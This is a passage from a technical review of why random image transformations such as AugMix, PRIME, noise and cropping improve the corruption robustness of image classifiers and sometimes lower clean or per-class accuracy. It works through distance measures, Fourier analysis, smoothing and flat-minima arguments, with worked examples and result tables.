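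To examine this idea across many cases, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between a transformation and a corruption. They didn't compare pixels, because two operations can look alike and still produce different pixel values. They used the features in the last hidden layer of a trained network, a list of numbers that summarises the picture just before the network assigns a label. Write $h(x)$ for the features of image $x$. A transformation $t$ is then represented by the average change that it causes:

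$$v(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

Let $p_a$ be the transformation distribution used in training, $A$ a large sample from it, and $p_c$ the distribution of one corruption. The minimal sample distance is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\;\big\|\,v(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[v(c)]\,\big\|,$$

the distance from the average corruption to the closest transformation in the sample.

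In an invented example with only two features, motion blur changes them by (3, 4) on average, and three sampled transformations change them by (3, 3), (−5, 0) and (0, 8). Their distances from motion blur are 1, 8.9 and 5, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three transformations is 3.7 away from motion blur, but the measure does not use this average.

The choice of the minimum distance is based on an experiment in which Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Errors under impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero, so a few relevant examples were enough. The distance between averages grew steadily as the share fell, so it predicted the errors poorly.

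Each of AugMix's nine operations can be in or out of a training scheme, which gives $2^9 = 512$ schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each one. They compared each network's errors under every corruption with the minimal sample distance, computed from 100,000 sampled transformations. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. Schemes with horizontal shifts were much closer to motion blur but no closer to impulse noise. The opposite held for solarising, which, like impulse noise, adds bright pixels to the picture.

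The correlation was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness varies too much from photograph to photograph for their features to represent it well.

A correlation doesn't show that resemblance causes the gains, but another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They ranked 100,000 AugMix transformations by their distance from the test corruptions and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 1,000 transformations picked at random worked as well as full AugMix, which would normally generate five million. The closest 100 or so did slightly better than full AugMix, but using only close transformations never gained much more than one percentage point. Using the most distant ones made results about five points worse. A broad distribution is therefore a sensible choice when the corruption is unknown, because irrelevant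 transformations do little harm and a wider range is more likely to include some that resemble the corruption.

If the gains on ImageNet-C arise because the training transformations resemble its corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and sampled 100,000 test sets of ten, all about as hard for a standard network as ImageNet-C. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from the original benchmark. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and distortions like those of light passing through water. The table gives the improvement in corrupted accuracy over a standard ResNet-50, in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise inside a random square of the image.

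| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain was smaller on the new benchmark. AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on the familiar benchmark, but on the new one AugMix keeps more than half of its benefit and Patch Gaussian keeps almost none. Harder corruptions alone don't explain this, because networks whose robustness comes mainly from more data or a better design showed no consistent drop.

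Even these figures may overstate how well the methods transfer. One of the ten corruptions, blue noise, is conceptually close to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that the large distance they calculated for it may be a failure of their measure. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AugMix's gain would be 3.1 points and Patch Gaussian's 0.2.

Resemblance between training transformations and test corruptions also fails to explain some results. Stylised images look like none of the ImageNet-C corruptions, but training on them still improves accuracy on those corruptions. The two noises in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues look alike to a person, but training on one did not help with the other, so people cannot reliably judge by eye which corruptions are similar for a network. Measuring the distance between features can identify which transformations are likely to help,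 but not what the network learns from them.

### Coarse and fine detail

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an account of what noise training changes, based on Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of striped patterns, or waves. Low-frequency waves have broad stripes and make up gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top. High-frequency waves have narrow stripes and make up fur, sharp edges and speckle. A low-pass filter removes the high-frequency waves and leaves a blurry picture. A high-pass filter removes the low-frequency waves and leaves faint traces of edges and texture.

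Classifiers can use either coarse patterns or fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. The networks reached over 30% accuracy on images that looked like simple globs of colour, and over 50% using fine detail that people can hardly see. A standard network is therefore likely to rely on fine detail, and it loses accuracy when a corruption destroys that detail.

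Corruptions affect different parts of this spectrum. For a corruption $C$, the difference $C(x) - x$ is what the corruption has added or removed, and its high-frequency share is

$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2},$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Photographs contain much less fine detail than coarse, so the noise swamps the fine detail first. Many blurs also mainly alter fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast mostly alter the broad waves.

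On this account, noise training makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to rely on coarse structure instead. This helps when a corruption damages fine detail but hurts when it damages coarse structure. Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding one wave at a time to the test images and recording the errors. A standard CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the broadest waves. Noise training greatly reduced the errors from fine waves but made the network slightly more sensitive to the broadest ones.

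They also trained a network with a low-pass filter in front of it, so that it could not use fine detail. If their explanation is right, this network should have similar strengths and weaknesses to the noise-trained one. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of images classified correctly.

| Test images | Standard | Noise training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
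| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 86.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 |

Both networks perform better under shot noise and glass blur and worse in fog and low contrast, as the explanation implies, but the results match it only partly. Noise training hurts performance in fog and low contrast more than removing the fine detail outright does, and it slightly hurts performance under motion blur. Its large gain under glass blur may have little to do with blur, because glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random, and Mintun and colleagues found that it behaved more like noise than like the other blurs.

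How much noise training reduces accuracy in fog also depends on the training procedure. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, and their ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 57.2 to 47.4% in fog and from 44.5 to 35.8% at low contrast. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and left half of the images clean, and their network lost only two percentage points in fog and none at low contrast. A more varied set of operations, such as AutoAugment's, can avoid the loss.

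The frequency account fails more seriously for coarse corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 74.3 to 46.3% in the densest fog and from 96.1 to 90.9% in the lightest, although the analogy with ordinary noise suggested that the training would help. The network became more robust to individual broad waves, but not to fog.

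Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail because photographs contain little of it, but can't ignore the coarse structure that makes up most of the picture. Another possible reason is that their noise matched the strength of fog's waves at each frequency but not how those waves line up, which is much of what makes fog look like fog. In either case, knowing which frequencies a corruption affects is not enough to choose a transformation that protects against it.

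### Smoothing the classifier's response

For small random noise, a short calculation shows what training on altered images does. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output, here a single number, and $y$ the target. Let $e$ be noise whose components are independent, each with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. When $e$ is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+e) \approx f(x) + \nabla f \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e .$$

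The gradient $\nabla f$ contains the slope of $f$ for each pixel value. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how $f$ curves. Subtracting $y$, squaring and keeping terms up to second order in $e$ gives

$$(f(x+e)-y)^2 \approx (f-y)^2 + 2(f-y)\,\nabla f \cdot e + (\nabla f \cdot e)^2 + (f-y)\,e^{\top} H e .$$

The next step is to average over the noise. The second term vanishes because $e$ has mean 0. In the last two terms, products of different noise components average to zero and each squared component averages to $s^2$, so

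$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+e)-y)^2\big] \approx (f-y)^2 + s^2\,|\nabla f|^2 + s^2\,(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f ,$$

where the Laplacian $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. Training on noisy images is therefore roughly the same as training on clean images with two extra terms in the loss. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits results of this kind to work by Bishop and An in the mid-1990s.

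The first extra term penalises large gradients. A network with a small gradient gives nearly the same output when the pixels change a little, so *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) describes the trained function as flat near the training data. The second term involves the Laplacian, which *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (2017) explains as a measure of how much a function differs at each point from its local average. This term has little effect once the network fits its training images well, because $f-y$ is then close to zero.

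This is easy to check for a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The gradient is $w$ and the Laplacian is zero, so the noise adds exactly $s^2|w|^2$, which is the penalty ridge regression uses to keep a model's weights small. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) confirms that the equivalence is exact for linear regression. For logistic regression, whose loss is closer to that of an image classifier, the approximate penalty also favours confident predictions, so smoothing is not the only effect.

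The approximation holds only for small changes. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$, with target $y=0.9$ and zero-mean Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s=0.1$, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.052, and the exact average is 0.0523. For $s=1$, the formula gives 4.21, but the exact average is 7.21. The formula leaves out the term $3s^4$, which is 0.0003 in the first case and 3 in the second.

Most of the transformations that work well are not small in this sense. Shifting a sharply textured picture by a few pixels changes many pixel values greatly, and Rusak and colleagues also got their best results with strong noise. The calculation is still a useful guide near each image, and it extends to other transformations. If a transformation changes the image by $\delta = T_g(x)-x$ and the network already fits the image, the main extra term is $\mathbb{E}[(\nabla f \cdot \delta)^2]$. This term penalises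 slopes only in the directions in which the transformation moves the image. Random noise moves the image in all directions but a shift moves it in very few, so training on shifts should help mainly with corruptions that change the image in a similar way. For small changes, the explanations based on smoothing and on resemblance are therefore nearly the same.

There is some direct evidence that noise training has a smoothing effect well beyond tiny changes to an image. Rusak and colleagues added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to test images until the network changed its answer. The median distance between the original and noisy images at that point was 39.0 for a standard ResNet-50 and 74.8 after noise training.

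Stability against small changes is not enough to protect a network from corruptions. Adversarial training applies to each image the small change that most raises the loss, which makes a network much less sensitive to such changes. But Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 29.1% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 39.2% for the standard network. Its accuracy in fog was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the standard network. It was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, which explains part of the overall drop but far from all of the 40-point drop in fog.

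### Flat minima

The smoothing argument concerns changes to the image, which *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* links to changes in the network's parameters. Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the parameters $\theta$ at which the training loss is low. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly in any direction, and sharp if it rises quickly. Researchers have often found that networks at flat minima do better on new data.

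The link is easy to see in a model with one parameter, $f(x) = \theta x$. With $\theta = 2$ and $x = 3$, the output is 6. Raising $x$ to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising $\theta$ to 2.2. For a network, the theory approximates both kinds of change as linear. An image change $\delta$ and a parameter change $\Delta$ then have the same effect when

$$J_x\,\delta = J_\theta\,\Delta ,$$

where the matrices $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ contain the slopes of the outputs with respect to the pixels and the parameters.

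Suppose that the transformed copies of each training image fill a ball of radius $\gamma_A$ around it, and that the network has zero loss on all of them. Every sufficiently small parameter change has the same effect as some image change within the ball, so it can't raise the loss either. The minimum is therefore flat, at least up to the radius

$$\gamma_\Theta = \gamma_A \Big/ \max_x \frac{\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}}{\sigma^{x}_{\min}} .$$

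Here $\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}$ is the output's strongest response to a parameter change of unit size, and $\sigma^{x}_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $J_x$, which measures its weakest response to the image changes that matter. The last step is an upper limit on the error on a new distribution $T$, such as foggy photographs, for a network trained on images from $D$:

$$\text{error on } T \;<\; \text{training error} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}(D,T) + \text{a term that shrinks as } \gamma_\Theta \text{ grows}.$$

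The argument makes the demanding assumptions that the linear approximation holds, both matrices have full rank, and the training loss is zero on every transformed image. It also requires the transformed copies to fill a ball, which is even harder to achieve. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, but AugMix makes each copy from at most a few dozen random numbers. Its copies therefore can't fill a ball in 3,072 dimensions, however many it makes, just as a curve can't fill a room. Of the transformations discussed so far, only noise added independently to every pixel clearly meets this condition.

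The upper limit on the error is also weak. $\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$ measures how easily one could tell the two distributions apart, and it doesn't depend on the transformations. If no foggy picture could pass for a clean one, $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$ equals 1, and the upper limit on the error rate is more than 100%. The formula can't explain why one transformation helps with fog and another with blur.

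The paper tests a looser version of the idea, that methods producing some copies close to the original should lead to flatter minima and more robust networks. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix copies lay within a distance of 0.5 from the original image. The share was 3.8% for RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, and 0.12% for PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the image. DeepAugment and StyleAug, a form of random style transfer, produced almost no copies this close. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter minima than standard training on all three of the paper's measures, while DeepAugment and StyleAug were better on some measures and worse on others.

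The robustness results fit this division, at least on CIFAR. The first three methods lowered the corruption error on CIFAR-100-C from 59.1 to between 35.1 and 46.6, and the other two raised it. On ImageNet, DeepAugment does produce copies near the original, and there it lowered the error from 69.4 to 56.7.

The theory explains the results less well within the groups. PixMix had far fewer close copies than AugMix but was more robust on every corruption benchmark in the paper. On ImageNet, AugMix had as many close copies as DeepAugment but left the error practically unchanged, at 69.3. StyleAug, with no close copies, did best on PACS, which tests whether a classifier can recognise objects in unfamiliar styles such as sketches and cartoons. Copies near the original may also help simply because they keep the network training on pictures much like the clean ones. StyleAug's low clean accuracy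 on ImageNet is consistent with this and probably explains part of its poor result on corrupted images.

### What changes inside the network

All four accounts treat the network as a whole, but Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined which layers improve in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. The shallow layers, which come first, respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and the deep layers combine these into objects. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual layers in a ResNet-50 and measured how much accuracy each classifier lost when the images were corrupted. AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe all reduced this drop in accuracy for deep layers, such as the 40th and 49th, but the 1st and 10th layers remained almost as sensitive to corruption as in a standard network.

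Training on random transformations therefore seems to help the deep layers make better use of damaged features, without making the features themselves much more stable. That would help explain why the gains depend so heavily on how closely a corruption resembles the training transformations, because deep layers that have learned to correct for one pattern of damage may not be able to correct for another. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

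Yang and colleagues found that in a standard ResNet-18, the shallow features of clean and corrupted images were most alike early in training and then gradually diverged. They tried two ways of preserving the early state. One was to freeze the shallow layers early and continue training only the deep ones. The other was to let training proceed, later rewind the shallow layers to a saved early state, and then change them only slowly. A standard ResNet-50, trained without advanced augmentation, classified 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and rewinding to 43.1%, and rewinding with strong augmentation reached 46.5%.

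The networks gained robustness without training on images that resemble the corruptions, so such a resemblance can't explain these gains. The other explanations fit better. Networks with frozen or rewound layers made fewer errors when Yang and colleagues disturbed the middle and high frequencies. The networks' loss also rose less when the input changed.

The reason for the improvement is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues froze the shallow layers of a smaller network at different times, from 0 to 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and found that later freezing was slightly worse. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves these layers with their random starting values. If that works as well as freezing them a little later, the benefit may come from preventing them from specialising in clean images rather than from anything robust they learn early in training.

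Freezing and rewinding the shallow layers also help less when a network already trains on random transformations. With AugMix, freezing lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 71.7% to 70.8% and left clean accuracy unchanged. Rewinding lowered the mCE to 68.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.1%, and the error on ImageNet-C-bar rose slightly. The public AugMix network, trained with a consistency loss but without freezing or rewinding, had a lower mCE than either, at 65.3%.

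## Why transformations can lower clean accuracy

Random transformations can lower clean accuracy in several ways, each of which needs a different remedy. A network that learns to ignore a feature of an image loses any information that feature carried about the label, so the same change can raise accuracy on corrupted images and lower it on clean ones. Clean accuracy can also fall because transformed copies have the wrong labels, because the network is too small or too briefly trained for the wider range of images, or because the extra data lead training to a worse solution.

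### Transformations that change the label

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of handwritten 6s and 9s, and each image is rotated by 180° with probability $q$ but keeps its label. A rotated 9 looks like a 6, so a fraction $q$ of the training images that look like an upright 6 have the label 9. A network that fits these data well gives an upright 6 a probability of $1-q$ of being a 6. If $q$ is below one half, the network still labels every upright digit correctly, but with less confidence.

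Now suppose that 9s are three times as common as 6s. The probability that the network gives to the correct label of an upright 6 becomes

$$\frac{1-q}{(1-q)+3q},$$

which drops below one half once $q$ exceeds 1/4. At $q=0.3$ it is 44%, so the network labels every upright 6 as a 9. It still recognises all the 9s, and its overall accuracy on the two digits is 75%. Wrong labels can thus leave accuracy untouched up to a point and then ruin the rarer class.

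Heavy blur does harm in a different way, by removing details that distinguish classes. If two species of sparrow differ only in the fine streaks on their breasts, blurred photographs of the two look the same, and the network can do no better than chance at telling them apart. But a blurred sparrow doesn't look like a sharp photograph of the other species, so it doesn't train the network to mislabel sharp photographs. As long as enough sharp copies remain, the main harm is wasted training.

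Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, that if some transformed images no longer match their labels and a network still fits every label perfectly, it learns a function that differs from the true one. This is true almost by definition, and it concerns the transformed images. Clean accuracy suffers directly only if the mislabelled images resemble clean images of another class, as an upside-down 9 resembles a 6.

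One test for label damage is whether trained networks still recognise the transformed pictures. Balestriero and colleagues ran this test on six standard ImageNet networks using random crops, which cut out part of a photograph and enlarge it. On average, recognition got worse once a crop kept less than about 30% of the image. Some classes were still recognised at 8%, while others became harder to recognise below around 50%. A network's failure doesn't prove that a person would fail too, but largely the same classes were fragile across all six networks.

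Cropping can change what a photo shows, much as rotating a 9 can make it look like a 6. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a close crop of a car, which can show only a wheel but keeps the label "car". The network learns to call wheels cars, so its accuracy on the "wheel" class falls.

### Loss of useful detail

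Clean accuracy can fall even if every transformed image keeps a correct label, because the network stops using features that the transformation makes unreliable. Yin and colleagues trained a low-pass network, which could not use fine detail, and it was about four percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than their standard network. Training with noise also makes a network rely less on fine detail.

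Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, compared adding Gaussian noise to the whole image with Patch Gaussian, which adds it to a square patch. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Dataset | Standard | Noise everywhere | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
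| Shake-Shake (larger) | CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.4 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-200 (larger) | ImageNet | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.7 |

The noise applied to the whole image was mild, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patch Gaussian used noise up to ten times as strong, yet it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It added noise only within a square covering at most two-thirds of each CIFAR image, so every training image kept a sharp region where fine detail was still informative.

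Lopes and colleagues checked this explanation by testing networks on images that contained only fine detail. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian did about as well as standard ones, while those trained with noise across the whole image did much worse. The researchers used stronger noise here than for the results in the table to make the differences easier to see, so this check is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

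Some images consist almost entirely of fine detail. One example is laser speckle, the grainy pattern that a laser beam produces on a rough surface, which depends on the material's microscopic structure. Salem and Diab (2026), in *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, trained two kinds of network to recognise 30 materials from such patterns. They tried 20 augmentation schemes on each kind, with three random starts per scheme, for a total of 120 networks. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines the share of a network's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's images it identifies, then averages the result over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

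Every scheme with Gaussian blur scored below 0.11 on average. EfficientNet-B0, the stronger of the two networks, scored about 0.23 at best with noise drawn separately for each pixel. Noise shared between neighbouring pixels preserved the grain of the pattern and was associated with higher scores in both networks, although this estimate comes from a regression on only 20 schemes per network.

Salem and Diab conclude that blur and independent noise destroy the signal. A blur that leaves a dog recognisable can remove the grain that distinguishes one material from another. But if a scheme blurred every training image, part of the collapse in accuracy may have occurred simply because its networks were never trained on the sharp grain in the test images. Testing the same networks on blurred speckle would distinguish between the two explanations, because high accuracy would mean that the signal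 had survived the blur.

### Too little capacity or training

A network that trains on transformed images has to fit a wider range of images with the same number of parameters. If this is what lowers clean accuracy, a larger network should lose less. The ImageNet results in the table above fit that prediction. Training with noise lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.8 points, while the much deeper ResNet-200 lost nothing. But when Lopes and colleagues doubled the maximum noise, ResNet-200's accuracy fell to 78.1%.

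On CIFAR-10, the larger network lost 2.2 points and the smaller one 2.1. Lost detail is a more likely cause than a shortage of capacity, since both networks are large for such a small dataset. Losing detail may lower accuracy here because an image only 32 pixels wide has little coarse structure for a network to use instead.

The effect of training time is harder to isolate. After 90 passes through ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%. After 180 passes, with AutoAugment's operations used both in the baseline and alongside Patch Gaussian, it raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3%. Either the longer training or the addition of AutoAugment could have turned the loss into a gain.

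PRIME's effect on clean accuracy is similarly uncertain. When Modas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy was 85.9% with PRIME and 88.0% with standard training. On full ImageNet, clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher with PRIME, but that network had 100 extra passes through the training data. Measuring how much of the gain was due to PRIME would require a standard network trained for equally long.

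### Correctly labelled data that still hurts

Clean accuracy can fall even when the labels are correct and the network is large enough. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an extra data point raises the error, although the labels are exact and the model can represent the true function perfectly.

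Take a linear model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with true weights $(1,0)$, so that only the first input matters. The inputs are independent with mean 0, and their variances are 1 and 10. The average squared error on test data is then

$$1\cdot(w_1-1)^2 + 10\cdot w_2^2 .$$

An error in the second weight costs ten times as much as an equal error in the first, because the second input varies more.

If several pairs of weights fit the training data, the training method picks the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Without any data on these two inputs, it picks $(0,0)$, and the test error is 1. (In the full example there is a third input, and the original training data determine only its weight.)

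Now add the point $x=(1,1)$ with $y=1$, which is correct, since $1\cdot1+0\cdot1=1$. Any fit must satisfy $w_1+w_2=1$, and the pair with the smallest norm is $(0.5,0.5)$. The test error becomes

$$(0.5-1)^2 + 10\cdot0.5^2 = 0.25+2.5 = 2.75 .$$

The new point improved the first weight but introduced an error in the second, which had been correct by luck. With true weights of $(1,0)$, adding this point increases the error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. If both variances were 1, it would lower the error from 1 to 0.5.

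Adding a second correct point, $x=(1,-1)$ with $y=1$, removes the problem, because the only fit is then $(1,0)$, which has zero error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove more generally that extra data are safe if they determine every weight, or if all directions have the same variance. A single extra point is also safe if it lies along one of the principal directions of the data, which here are the two axes.

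They also give a curve-fitting example that is closer to training on transformed copies. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie on it. A smooth curve through these points is almost a straight line, which follows the staircase well overall. Adding slightly shifted copies of the points shows that each step is flat. A smooth curve that fits these flat steps has to bend sharply between them, and it strays far from the staircase where data are rare.

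Deep networks resemble these models in that they usually have many parameter settings that fit the training images, and extra images can change which of them training finds. But training a deep network does not simply pick the smallest weights, and classification accuracy is not a squared error. The example proves that correct augmentation can do harm and suggests that too narrow a set of transformations may be risky, but it can't be used to predict whether shears will lower the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

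Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered the clean accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 95.2% to 87.3%. The gap between standard and adversarial training narrowed as they used more training images, as one would expect if incomplete data were the cause. If the network lacked capacity, more images should, if anything, have widened the gap. Ordinary random transformations, by contrast, raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1% in their tests, which combined rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to about 10% of the image.

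### PRIME at different strengths

Modas and colleagues measured how transformation strength affects accuracy on clean and corrupted images by multiplying all of PRIME's strengths by a common factor $\alpha$ and training a new ResNet-18 for each value of $\alpha$. They tried 100 values between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10, and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100. To save time, they trained for only 30 passes and left out the consistency loss.

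As the transformation strength $\alpha$ increased from its lowest value, clean accuracy fell while corrupted accuracy rose, peaking at about $\alpha=0.2$ on CIFAR-10 and $\alpha=1$ on ImageNet-100. Beyond the peak, both accuracies declined slightly, so there is a trade-off between them only at lower strengths. The standard PRIME settings, which correspond to $\alpha=1$, were about right for ImageNet-100 but roughly five times too strong for CIFAR-10, at least in such short training.

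The sweep can't show why clean accuracy falls, because a stronger transformation makes more labels wrong, widens the range of images and hides more detail at the same time. It also varies only the strength of the transformations, whereas Modas and colleagues varied the kinds in a separate experiment on ImageNet-100.

| Transformations in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
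| None | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| Filters | 87.3 | 64.1 |
| Displacements | 87.0 | 53.8 |
| Colour curves | 86.9 | 59.9 |
| All three | 87.1 | 68.8 |

Using all three families of transformations lowered clean accuracy no more than using one, and it gave the best result on corrupted images. One reason may be that PRIME applies at most three operations in a row, however many families are available, so adding families does not distort each image more.

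### Why papers disagree about the same method

The table below gives the clean accuracy of standard training in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* and the percentage-point change with each of five methods.

| Dataset | Standard (%) | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.48 | −0.15 | −0.63 | −2.62 | −4.43 | −15.13 |
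| TinyImageNet | 64.74 | +0.34 | +5.35 | +2.23 | +4.76 | −14.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.25 | +5.35 | +5.52 | +5.50 | −9.33 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.82 | +5.58 | +9.38 | +9.86 | −15.57 | −26.06 |

Every method lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, but AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix raised it on the three smaller datasets. Dataset size probably explains much of this difference. CIFAR has only 50,000 training images, few enough for a network to memorise, and transformed copies make memorising harder. ImageNet has more than a million, so extra variety helps less, and the ResNet-18 in this experiment is small for the task, so it has less capacity to spare for learning the transformed images.

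The reported CIFAR gains are probably inflated, however, because the baseline is weak. The CIFAR-10 network is a Wide ResNet-40-2, and Raghunathan and colleagues reached 94.6% with the same design and standard training, over four points above the baseline. The baseline may have lacked the random flips and small shifts that most CIFAR recipes include. AugMix's 95.6% is only one point higher than 94.6%. Modas and colleagues, who also had a stronger baseline, found that AugMix added 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

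The ImageNet row comes from a single training run per method. A difference of 0.15 points could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that AugMix lowers clean accuracy. The losses for DeepAugment and StyleAug are too large to attribute to chance.

For AugMix on ImageNet, Modas and colleagues report a gain instead, from 76.1 to 77.5%. Several differences could account for it:

- Their figures are for ResNet-50. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* adapted a recipe for ResNet-50 with 90 passes through the data, but used ResNet-18 and 50 passes to save time.
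- Their AugMix network had trained with a consistency loss.
- Their AugMix network and the standard one may have trained for different lengths of time.

The AugMix training recipe seems to affect clean accuracy even when the network is the same. The ResNet-50 that Yang and colleagues trained with AugMix reached 76.1% on clean images, no better than a standard one. The results for DeepAugment differ more, with clean accuracy rising by 0.6 points in the public ResNet-50 and falling by 4.4 points in the ResNet-18. When Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 themselves on ImageNet-100, DeepAugment lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. These results are consistent with the idea that strong transformations reduce clean accuracy more in small networks, but none of these experiments changed only the size of the network.

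Style transfer is a similar case. On TinyImageNet, StyleAug lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, but Siedel and colleagues raised it by about two points with their own stylised images. They had tuned how many images to stylise and how strongly, whereas the StyleAug experiment used a strength setting of 1.0. The amount and strength of stylisation may therefore matter more than whether it is used at all.

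### Losses that the average hides

Random transformations can raise average accuracy while greatly lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 20 times at each of several strengths of random cropping, from no cropping to crops that kept as little as 8% of the image. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. According to a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to help 4.5% of the classes. The figure was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, both newer designs.

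The loss of accuracy can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues reused the trained networks on iNaturalist, a collection with 10,000 classes of living things, and trained only a simple classifier on top. Cropping during the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%.

Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and doesn't alter the images, also helped some classes and hurt others. Damaged labels therefore can't fully explain the uneven effects. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures this unevenness by comparing the range of class accuracies with and without augmentation.

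Kirichenko and colleagues found that faults in ImageNet's labels had exaggerated the harm. Many photographs show several objects or fit two classes equally well, but the original labels list only one correct answer. When the researchers rescored the networks with labels that include every plausible answer, the number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. The strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy for barn spiders, so the most striking example of harm was largely due to faulty labels. The losses in the remaining 37 classes are also somewhat uncertain. Four points is only two of the 50 test images in each class, and each loss is measured from the best result at any cropping strength, which may be partly luck.

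They also sorted the confusions behind the largest losses:

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same class | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

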